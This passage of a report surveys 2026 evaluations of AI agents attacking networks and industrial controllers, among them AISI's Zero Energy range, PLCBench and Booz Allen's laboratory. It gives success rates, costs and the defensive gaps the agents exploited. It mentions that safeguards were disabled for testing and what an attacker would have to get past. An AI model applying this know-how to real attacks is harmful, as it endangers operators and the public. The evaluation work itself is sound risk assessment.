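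By that point, AISI had too few long tasks to tell at what length the models would start to fail. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Another weakness is that AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. Still, the fast growth does not depend on a single model or on AISI's choice of tasks. The doubling time from before Mythos Preview stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and METR's tests on software tasks imply 4.2 months.

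### The Last Ones

AISI's first corporate range, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete it, and later raised the figure to 20. Because the estimate changed this much, it is a rough measure of how much expert labour an agent replaces.

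AISI first tested models released between August 2024 and February 2026, from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. None finished, though Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 16 steps. The comparison is a little unfair to the oldest models, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were limited to 10 million tokens while the later models could use up to 100 million.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so its seven unsuccessful runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 managed. Much of its lead therefore came from the three runs it completed.

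GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the whole attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI later reported 3 of 10. According to Digital Watch, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent on a set of expert-level puzzles and Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent. Both models still failed most of their attempts at the whole attack.

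In May, AISI reported that a later saved version (checkpoint) of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still gain a lead this large by luck nearly one time in five. But the newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, which makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that abilities can jump without a new release, so a test result applies to the version tested and may already be out of date for a product with the same name.

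AISI concluded from the April results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own once someone had given it access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

### Token budgets and repeated attempts

On The Last Ones, models kept completing more steps as they used more tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve further with more. In the puzzle tests used to calculate time horizons, AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that cap, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The cap makes old and new models comparable, but it understates what the newest models can do, because they gain the most from extra tokens.

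The token budget matters for uplift because an attacker can raise it with money, without extra skill. On a later range, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run, which cost $168. At about $2.30 per million tokens, a budget of 100 million tokens would cost roughly $230. A model's failure with a small budget is therefore weak evidence that it would fail for a criminal willing to spend a few hundred dollars.

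An attacker can also try again after a failure. A model that succeeds in three attempts out of ten has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, if the attempts are independent. On a monitored network, unlike an undefended range, each failed attempt might alert the defenders.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from SpecterOps, a US security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security, helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists protections including a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software on each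 machine that blocks suspicious activity).

The designers deliberately built no route through these defences. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, relaying another outlet's summary, reports that the NCSC's reviewers had not found a complete route. The agent started on a machine connected to the network, without a network login. To succeed, it had to gain administrative control of the research section and prove it by recovering a scrambled form of the chief administrator's password.

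AISI published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. All three models came from OpenAI.

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short one further run by GPT-6 Astra, as Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Some news reports said GPT-6.2 Astra took about five hours. That figure is for its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

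GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, is still far too large to be luck. GPT-5.6 Sol dates from July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra from mid-November, about four months later. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," as quoted by Engadget from the Guardian.

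The Astra models received only an objective, with no procedure to follow. When they could not break into a service by known means, they formed hypotheses about how it worked, designed experiments, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security reports that no earlier AISI range had produced this behaviour. The models therefore did more than add speed and scale, which is mainly what Google DeepMind's team expected of AI in early 2025.

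The model's tokens cost $168, which would pay for about 40 minutes of a specialist's time at the $500,000 salary that the DeepMind team assumed. The $168 doesn't include the cost of gaining access to a real network, and criminals can't simply buy the version of the model that AISI tested.

### The conditions of the Zero Energy test

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, so the test measured what the models can do but not how often the public versions would refuse. A criminal would have to get around those safeguards and OpenAI's monitoring, or find a comparable model without them.

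A misconfigured router made the task easier than AISI had intended. The models could reach protected internal servers from their starting machine without first breaking into the company's outward-facing systems, though they still had no passwords. AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise", a term security testers use for an exercise that begins as if an intruder were already inside. Zero Energy is therefore weak evidence about breaking in from the internet, but still good evidence about the later stages, which the models had to work through. AISI plans to correct the error and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

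Two other conditions probably helped the models. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they did not work well with the software that ran the simulation. Credential Guard protects login secrets from intruders already on a machine, so turning it off may have made accounts easier to steal. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Diario TI dates the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November, so the machines were at least ten weeks behind on updates, though many real companies are further behind.

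The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines. AISI notes that this is unusual, because most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins and security. The network also had no real users and none of the forgotten accounts and outdated systems that build up in a real company. The effect of these differences is hard to judge, because a large network takes longer to explore but also contains more mistakes to exploit. The attackers of Colonial Pipeline, for example, got in through a forgotten account.

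AISI ran the tests with the internet off, so the agents could not look up documentation or download tools. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a person to steer the agent might also have improved the results. For reasons like these, AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a fair description of the models' skill on this range, but the findings do not establish a minimum success rate against real companies, because the router error and the lack of defenders made the range easier.

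AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But the agents needed only an objective, which a person with no security training could have given them. That person would still have had to obtain the model, set it up and find a way into the network.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's reading

The NCSC responded on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he also said it was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

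Haigh nevertheless thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own. This is consistent with his warning, because Infosecurity Magazine also reports that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Many organisations have no good security team, so a model that can defeat above-average technical defences can be dangerous even if it can't evade such a team. According to Diario TI, Haigh added that the attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time.

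How fast defenders must react depends on the agent's speed. A team that reviews its alarms every morning might catch an agent that takes 42.6 hours, but one that takes five hours could start in the evening and finish before anyone looked. Haigh advised organisations to monitor continuously, to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, and to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He conceded that the individual measures were not new.

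### Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra

Irregular, the testing company that argues AI will end "attacker scarcity", evaluated GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI, the model's maker. Irregular sells such evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in good relations with AI developers and in public concern about AI-assisted hacking. AISI has no product to sell, but it too depends on developers for early access to their models.

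Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on three sets of tests. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on current, real software and hardware, with no planted weaknesses. CyScenarioBench has ten scenarios in which the model must carry out a multi-stage attack and adapt its plan when something fails. The Atomic Challenges are 22 narrower tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
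| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Across all levels of FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular assigned the levels by predicting each challenge's difficulty, but the predictions were not very accurate for these models, which both solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones. The score of zero at the elite level is clearer, but a model that solves 39 percent of the hard challenges might be close to solving its first elite challenge.

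The Atomic results support AISI's reason for building ranges. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved most of the narrow network tasks, so those tasks left little room to detect progress. On CyScenarioBench, where the model has to plan and recover from errors, GPT-6 Astra more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate and succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. AISI and Irregular used different tests, and both found that GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at long attacks.

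Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that the same model took over a hardened network every time, partly because "hardened" can mean different things. Zero Energy had strong defences, but it lacked some standard protections and recent updates, and an attacker could combine small weaknesses in several systems. Many FrontierCyber challenges instead require the model to break a single up-to-date product. In one of Irregular's examples, GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a common web browser and used it to run its own code. Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines such code, so an attacker would have needed a second flaw to take over an ordinary installation.

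### Active defenders

In April 2026, AISI said that its future ranges would include active monitoring, endpoint protection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy included endpoint protection, and the Astra models succeeded despite it. But Zero Energy had no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms and shut the intruder out. Irregular does not describe an opposing team in any of its three sets of tests.

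Irregular's evasion tasks come closest to filling this gap, and they are the only area besides the elite challenges in which GPT-6 Astra made almost no progress. A model that gets much better at breaking in but no better at hiding should help attackers most on networks that nobody monitors, which makes a small water supplier a more likely victim than a bank that analysts monitor overnight. The evidence for this is thin because the Atomic Challenges include only 22 tasks in total, and evading detection in a short exercise may differ from staying hidden for a month.

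Besides detecting intruders, defenders mislead them, change passwords and rebuild machines, so what an agent has learned about the network may stop being true during the attack. A test with defenders would show whether an agent notices such changes. It could also show a weakness in the defence, if agents moved through the network faster than people could agree on what to disconnect.

### The stages the tests cover

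For indirect disruption, AISI's corporate ranges cover the middle of the attack chain. The agents explored a network, took over accounts, moved between machines and gained control. They did not have to deceive an employee or buy a stolen password to get in, and they did not have to stop the simulated company's work, which never came to a halt. AISI scored control of the network, and a run on Zero Energy succeeded as soon as the agent recovered the administrator's scrambled password.

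An attacker who controls an ordinary office network needs few further technical steps to disrupt it. An administrator can usually install software on many machines at once, and a criminal with that access can rent ransomware to install. The attacker would still have to deal with backups and finish before staff intervened. Whether customers then lost a service would depend on how the victim responded.

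An attack's overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so the other stages limit how much an agent can raise it by improving only the middle ones. The agent could have a larger effect on the number of attacks, because the attacker would no longer need a skilled person for the middle stages.

Hijackers often go through a cloud account, and Zero Energy had no cloud services, so the ranges cover less of a typical hijacking. Taking over every machine in a company may even be a mistake for a hijacker who wants to stay unnoticed. Irregular's tests on real products are more relevant. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server, and an intruder who can do that already has computing power to use. Neither body tested how long a hijacker could keep such access. The median Zero Energy runs ended in less than two days, and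 nobody checked the machines for unusual activity or looked at a bill.

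## Tests on industrial control equipment

An agent that has taken over an office network has completed at most Stage 1 of an industrial attack, the intrusion. During 2026, several groups tested whether agents could also carry out Stage 2, interfering with the physical process. The agents worked on emulated substation devices, on real PLCs connected to simulated tanks, and in a laboratory built to resemble a factory. By October, they had succeeded at least some of the time in each setting.

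### Cooling Tower

In May 2026 AISI reported that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, in 3 of 10 attempts. That is half its success rate on the corporate range, so the industrial range may be harder, but the samples are too small to confirm it. The 95 percent confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts runs from about 7 to 65 percent.

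As on the corporate range, the agent started inside an undefended network, which made its task easier. But a test with a long chain of steps can also understate a model's abilities. An agent that gets stuck early never reaches the industrial equipment, so its failure doesn't show how it would have handled that equipment.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLCBench* that tests such as AISI's ranges do not measure whether the attacker can keep a physical process in a harmful state. Tests that start at the equipment can measure this, and they don't require the agent to get through an office network first.

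### Substation tasks

In a digital electrical substation, relays detect faults, circuit breakers cut the current, and these devices exchange messages over a network. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks set in such substations. In 30 tasks the agent read configuration files, for example to list the protection functions of a relay. In another 30 it analysed recorded network traffic, sometimes matching a device in one recording to the same device in another. In the remaining 21 it had to explore or manipulate a live, emulated device, for example by opening a circuit breaker. For the manipulation tasks, the evaluator checked the state of the device rather than relying on the agent's own account.

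Keppler and colleagues ran the tasks with and without a set of specialised tools. With the tools, the agent could call a ready-made function that produced a correct industrial message. Otherwise, it mostly typed commands into a general-purpose computer and had to compose the messages itself.

| Kind of task | GPT-5.1, without tools | GPT-5.1, with tools | Average of five models, without tools | Average of five models, with tools |
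|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | 95.7% | 94.7% | 77.5% | 92.8% |
| Recorded traffic | 85.0% | 93.3% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Live device | 60.1% | 98.1% | 41.0% | 79.4% |

The models could already use the vocabulary and file formats of substations, as their scores on configuration files show, but they had more trouble operating a live device. Agents often tried to change read-only values or lost track of the current step in a protocol that requires messages in a strict order. The tools removed most of this difficulty and nearly doubled the average score on the live device.

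That matters for uplift because someone only has to write such tools once. Two of the models, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5, are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters and run them without the developer's supervision. They solved 25.5 and 31.2 percent of the live tasks without the tools, and more than 82 percent with them, well above GPT-5.1's score without the tools. An attacker without access to a leading model might therefore compensate with better software.

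CritBench, however, tests single steps rather than whole attacks. A typical GPT-5.1 run finished within 25 seconds and cost three cents. The live device was software imitating a relay, with no simulated power grid behind it, so an "opened" breaker was only a changed value in a program. Keppler and colleagues caution that emulation cannot replace research on the manufacturers' own equipment. Their results show that a model with suitable tools can get a device to accept a harmful command, but a plant may withstand or reverse its effects.

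### From a reachable controller to sustained harm

PLCBench, published in August 2026, tests what happens after the controller has accepted the command. Zhou and colleagues connected each of four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers to a computer that simulated a physical process. The simulation sent sensor readings to the PLC, which ran its control program and returned commands for the pumps or heaters. The simulation then calculated the effect of those commands. This arrangement, called "hardware-in-the-loop", allows an agent to attack a real controller without affecting a real physical process.

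There were four processes:

- a single tank with a controlled level
- a heater with a controlled temperature
- a heated tank whose level and temperature affect each other
- four connected tanks fed by two pumps

In the tank and heater tests, the agent had to push one quantity past a limit. In the heated tank test, it had to make the level and the temperature high at the same time. The four-tank goal was the most awkward, because the agent had to make one tank very full while keeping another at a moderate level.

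The agent began with network access to the PLC, to simulate an intruder who had already gained it. It received the PLC's address, a description of the process, the harmful goal and a view of the process that it could consult as it worked. It did not know how the PLC communicated, what its stored values controlled or what program the PLC was running. It could use public software libraries and was limited to 100 actions and one hour.

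Zhou and colleagues tested five models three times on each of the 16 pairings of PLC and process, for a total of 240 runs. For every pairing, they first checked that the process remained stable for an hour without interference and that a script written with full knowledge of the set-up could cause the harm. Broken or impossible tests therefore do not explain the agents' failures.

An automatic evaluator then used records of the network traffic and the simulated process, instead of the agent's own claims, to determine how far each run got. A run counted as disturbing the process if a warning condition lasted five seconds, and as sustaining the harm if the agent met the full goal for 30 seconds.

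| Stage | Runs that reached it | Share of all 240 runs | Share of runs that reached the stage before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the PLC's service | 191 | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| Read data from it | 142 | 59.2% | 74.3% |
| Wrote data to it | 141 | 58.8% | 99.3% |
| Changed something that matters to the process | 137 | 57.1% | 97.2% |
| Disturbed the process | 115 | 47.9% | 83.9% |
| Sustained the harm | 75 | 31.3% | 65.2% |

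The agents failed in 165 runs. In 98 of them, the agent never read anything from the PLC. In 62, it made a relevant change but could not cause sustained harm. In the other five, it read data but made no relevant change. Once an agent could read the PLC's data, it almost always went on to make a relevant change, partly because Zhou and colleagues had deliberately left the PLCs open to such changes.

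The models differed a great deal:

| Model | Runs with sustained harm (of 48) | Pairings with at least one success (of 16) | Pairings with three successes (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 79 percent and produced half of all the successes. Its successful runs typically reached the goal after 38 actions. The overall success rate was 31.3 percent, but only Gemini 3.5 Flash had a rate that matched it. GPT-5.5's rate is a better indication of what a determined attacker could do.

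Most of GPT-5.5's lead came from the physical part of the attack, where one might have expected a language model to be weakest. GPT-5.5 made a relevant change in 40 of its 48 runs (83 percent), compared with 97 of 192 (51 percent) for the other four models, so it was about 1.6 times as likely to get that far. The gap was wider in the physical part, which was sustaining the harm after a relevant change. GPT-5.5 did this in 38 of 40 runs (95 percent) and the others in 37 of 97 (38 percent), which made it about 2.5 times as likely to succeed.

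Zhou and colleagues counted a refusal as a failure, so a model's score reflects its willingness as well as its ability.

### Communicating with an unfamiliar controller

Almost all of the 98 early failures came from two of the four PLCs. On one, agents found the service in all 60 runs but read data in only 12. On the other, they found the service in only 12 of 60 runs but read data in all 12. On the remaining two PLCs, agents read data in 118 of 120 runs.

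Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash read data from either of the two difficult PLCs. Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 failed in all 72 of their runs on those two. On the third PLC, the agent used all 100 actions in 40 of the 48 runs that found the service but read no data, so refusals do not explain most of the failures.

In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues replaced the four PLCs with a software controller that used one common industrial protocol, to test how much of the difficulty came from the variety of equipment. The five models made a relevant change in all 60 runs, compared with 57 percent of the runs on the real PLCs. Half of these 60 runs ended in sustained harm.

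That figure is roughly consistent with the main experiment. If every run on the real PLCs had reached a relevant change, and GPT-5.5 and the other models had then succeeded at the same rates as before, about 119 of the 240 runs would have sustained the harm. Removing the communication barrier would therefore have raised the success rate from 31 percent to about 50 percent.

The barrier is unlikely to last. Zhou and colleagues describe it as friction and advise operators not to rely on it. CritBench supports this, since ready-made tools greatly helped even the weaker models in its tests. An attacker who already has software that communicates with one manufacturer's PLCs can give it to an agent, which then doesn't have to work out how to communicate with them within an hour. The experiment can't isolate what made the two PLCs difficult, because each differed from the others in its protocol,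 internal software and available public libraries.

### Holding a process in a harmful state

A PLC keeps controlling the process while an attacker interferes with it. It may overwrite the attacker's change on its next pass through the control loop, and its protective rules may start a recovery when a value becomes extreme. A harmful change can therefore have no effect, or one that lasts a few seconds.

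| Process | Runs with a relevant change | Disturbed the process | Sustained the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tank | 34 | 31 | 25 |
| Heater, and heated tank | 70 | 65 | 39 |
| Four connected tanks | 33 | 19 | 11 |

In most of the failed runs with four connected tanks, the agents never disturbed the process, because a change that fills one tank also affects the rest. With the heater and the heated tank, the agents nearly always caused a disturbance but often couldn't sustain it. DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest case, since it disturbed the process in 20 of the 23 runs in which it had made a relevant change but sustained the harm in only five.

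Different attackers would count different outcomes as success. A saboteur who wants to ruin a particular machine may have to hold it in a precise state, as in the four-tank test. Someone who wants a small utility to stop work may only need to cause a disturbance that alarms the staff. The agents caused a disturbance in 115 runs, compared with 75 runs with sustained harm.

In the successful runs, the PLC's protective rules often didn't cover the harmful state. They reacted to extreme values of a single quantity, so an agent could hold a value just short of the extreme or combine two values that were each tolerable alone. Zhou and colleagues recommend protecting against harmful combinations too, with safety equipment that an attacker can't change through the same PLC.

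The agents caused sustained harm more often when they had better information. Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 runs on the two easy PLCs, this time giving the agents a fuller view of the process that included intermediate measurements, the state of the control loop and a summary of recent changes. The number of runs with a relevant change rose only from 86 to 89, but the share of those runs that ended in sustained harm rose from 44.2 percent (38 of 86) to 64.0 percent (57 of 89). If the runs were independent, an increase this large would occur by chance in only about one in 200 such experiments.

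An intruder who has reached the operators' screens can see much of what the fuller view contained. This supports the idea that an attacker with a good AI model may be limited more by a lack of data about the plant than by a lack of expertise. Operators need that data too, so they can't remove it. Zhou and colleagues suggest separating permission to view detailed measurements from permission to send commands.

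### The limits of a simulated process

Zhou and colleagues conclude that capable agents can learn what they need to know about a target by interacting with it, whereas attackers used to need that knowledge in advance. In their experiment, the agents worked out how an unfamiliar PLC communicated and which of its values affected the process, which supports the conclusion for that kind of knowledge. The agents did not have to work out what would harm the plant, because the task description told them.

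In a real attack, someone has to supply that goal. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), which draws on a review by the security company Kaspersky, treats the understanding this requires as what would-be saboteurs lack. A model might also be able to suggest the goal, but PLCBench did not test this.

The agents could also experiment freely. Their instructions encouraged them to make a small change, watch the process and try again. Nobody was on duty to notice a tank behaving strangely, switch the plant to manual control or disconnect the PLC. An agent that needs dozens of actions, several of which visibly affect the process, might be stopped in a staffed control room but might well finish at an unstaffed pumping station at night.

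The simulated processes were simple, with at most four tanks and two pumps under one PLC. A treatment works or a substation has many more interacting parts, as well as mechanical safeguards that no PLC controls. The experiment did not cover damage to equipment or effects across a whole plant. Thirty seconds in a bad state might wreck one machine and do nothing to another, so the 75 successes can't be counted as cases of damage.

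Some of the tests' limits could make them understate the threat. The agents had only an hour, general-purpose tools and no human help, whereas a real intruder can spend weeks on a target. Zhou and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 rather than GPT-6 Astra, which was much better than OpenAI's earlier models at long attacks on office networks.

### Adapting an exploit to another controller

The agents in PLCBench used the PLCs' ordinary means of communication. An attacker can instead exploit a flaw in a PLC's software, which may give deeper control over the device. Fadilpašić (2026) reported on such an attempt in *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*, a TechRadar news story published on 2 September. The story covered a study by Vedere Labs, the research group of the security company Forescout.

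The researchers already had a working exploit for one PLC model and wanted to adapt it to a similar model from the same manufacturer. They worked with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later with Claude Opus 4.6, which could use analysis software and test its ideas on a real PLC. They succeeded, but a researcher had to steer the model out of dead ends, correct false leads and explain parts of the PLC's software. Daniel dos Santos, who leads research at Vedere Labs, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI had not built the exploit entirely on its own.

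The last stage of the work took one session of eight and a half hours and cost $535.74 in model fees. Forescout grants that the same researcher might have finished sooner and more cheaply without AI. In this case, an expert may have gained nothing, and a beginner could not have given the model the help it needed. The difficulty was also very uneven, since Claude took only 12 minutes to produce two more working versions once the PLC would run the researchers' code.

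The researchers next tried to use the exploit to gain lasting control of the PLC, and one of Claude's attempts permanently disabled the device. An error like this would thwart an attacker who wanted to keep using the PLC, but it does not always protect the victim, because an attacker who only wanted to stop a plant might have succeeded.

Forescout considers the method less attractive to attackers than easier alternatives for now, but expects the required cost and expertise to fall. Its experiment covered one exploit and one target, and used models older than Mythos Preview. The larger reason for caution is that PLCs often accept ordinary commands from anyone who can reach them, so many attackers don't need an exploit, and the difficulty of writing one offers little protection against them.

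### Booz Allen's laboratory factory

In October 2026 Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting firm and government contractor, released preliminary findings from a test that combined the two stages of an industrial attack. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the company's isolated laboratory in Virginia contained hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real PLCs, a motor drive, a robotic arm and the software operators use to supervise a plant. The network had separate zones, like a working factory's.

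InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that Booz Allen used two advanced models, which it declined to name. The models received general directions and the boundaries of the network, but no engineering documents or advice about industrial equipment. They met all eight of Booz Allen's objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the industrial control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, the models found the robotic arm and moved it within minutes.

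The models recovered from mistakes, as the Astra models did on AISI's Zero Energy range. One altered the wrong version of an operator display, saw that nothing had changed in the control room and found the version in use. It also discovered that a single supervisory system had open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC it had identified. An intruder who controlled that system could send commands and show the operators false information. In PLCBench, the agent had to discover each PLC's protocol from nothing, but an intruder who captures a supervisory system can use its existing connections. Communicating with the PLCs may therefore be easier in a real plant than in the benchmark.

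The models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, as a skilled engineer might. That probably helps explain the 16 minutes, which is much shorter than the 15.4 hours GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed on Zero Energy, though the networks and goals differ too much for a direct comparison. A plant that has changed its default passwords should be harder to attack than Booz Allen's laboratory.

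Help Net Security reports that firewalls, network separation and security software on individual machines slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity. One PLC at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented the models from starting a motor remotely. When blocked, the models often found another way. They met all eight objectives, but some individual attempts failed, so eight out of eight is not their success rate per attempt.

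The models had to stop for human approval before any action with a physical effect and, according to InfoCom, before exploiting any weakness. An unskilled attacker could have done the same job if the humans approved every request, but if they rejected bad ideas, they contributed to the success. This difference matters for uplift, and the number of completed objectives doesn't show which happened.

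The physical results were also modest. The models moved an arm in a controlled way, but they did not have to damage it or keep a process in a harmful state while the controls counteracted them. Booz Allen's test covers more of the route to the equipment than PLCBench and ends at real machinery, but PLCBench defines harm more strictly and has many more runs.

Booz Allen estimates that such abilities can reduce the expertise an attacker needs, but this is a judgement, because it did not compare the models with human attackers. The firm also has a commercial interest in the findings. Its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises security services for industrial systems and the laboratory where the firm ran the test. That does not make the findings wrong, but Booz Allen chose the objectives, built the network and decided what to publish, and outsiders can't repeat the test without knowing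 which models it used.

### Attack plans

Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* describes a study that Frenos, another security company, published in October 2026. Frenos tested ten unnamed models on their ability to find weaknesses in industrial systems, including water and power systems, and plan attacks on them. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 percent of attempts.

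Of the 16,980 tests Frenos counted, 13,884 (82 percent) concerned a single decision, 2,520 (15 percent) were attempts at a complete plan, and 576 (3 percent) were simulated runs. Frenos gave the models information about the target systems, so the models did not have to find it.

A study that scores attack plans misses failures that appear only when a plan is carried out. In PLCBench, agents that had already made a relevant change to a PLC failed to sustain the harm in 45 percent of cases. Many of them had the right idea about where to interfere but failed because of how the process behaved. Frenos itself says that the models in its study sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have, and that the study did not demonstrate an ability to choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

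Frenos also has a product to sell. CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry’s First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog* describes the company as a provider of simulated attack tests for industrial networks. Its customers buy analyses of how an attacker might get through their systems, and producing these takes a skill close to the one the study measured.

The best open-weight model from outside the United States scored 36.2 percent, and the best American one scored 5.2 percent. A difference in ability is the more likely explanation for this gap. Yeni Şafak presents the gap as evidence about safeguards, but safeguards should lower the scores of commercial models, which were the highest. PLCBench found a similar pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7, whose developers usually publish their models' parameters, sustained the harm in 14 of 96 runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in far more than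 14 of its 48 runs.

If this gap persists, developers of the leading commercial models can still limit who uses the most capable systems for such attacks. CritBench suggests that the gap depends on the task. With specialised tools, the two open-weight models it tested came close to GPT-5.1 on tasks involving files and traffic, and they solved most of the live tasks. Better tools may help less with planning an attack or controlling an unfamiliar process, which demand more from the model itself.

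US government laboratories have begun similar work. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, which saved them a lot of time. This account comes from Claude's developer, and it is weak evidence about beginners because the users were specialists. In July 2026, the US Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* announced Stormbreaker, which the department built with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to evaluate AI agents in power systems and other industrial environments. Evaluators with no product to promote could use it to check the companies' claims.

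## Experiments with people assisted by AI

The agents in these tests worked alone or under specialist supervision. A RAND trial published in May 2026 instead compared people with and without AI and found no clear benefit from 2025 models. A month later, RAND reported that newer agents could solve the same challenges with almost no human help.

### What a comparison group adds

Suppose 60 percent of novices with an AI model break into a test network. If 55 percent of novices with only a search engine also succeed, AI has added five percentage points, but if only 5 percent do, it has added 55. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign AI access at random, so the two groups should differ in little else.

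The measured uplift depends on what the control group is allowed to use. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes an early experiment, from June 2023, in which people of differing skill played cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines and existing online resources. It has since become harder to keep a control group from using AI. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of AI assistance in various fields. One expected far more cheating than in a drug trial, because people in the control group can easily open a chatbot. Such cheating makes the measured uplift too small.

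Some evaluators use the word "uplift" without comparing people who have AI with people who don't. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure uplift by having AI agents solve hacking puzzles alone. Such a score can understate uplift, because a person might correct the agent's mistakes. It can also overstate uplift if the person asks vague questions, misjudges the answers or could have done the task anyway.

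Researchers also can't easily stand in for beginners. Forescout asked whether inexperienced attackers could use agents to find and exploit new flaws, but its own researchers operated the agents, and a novice might not have noticed when an agent was wrong. All the models completed two benchmark tasks that involved finding flaws, half produced a simple exploit on their own, and only two produced one in a more complex setting.

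### RAND's randomised trial

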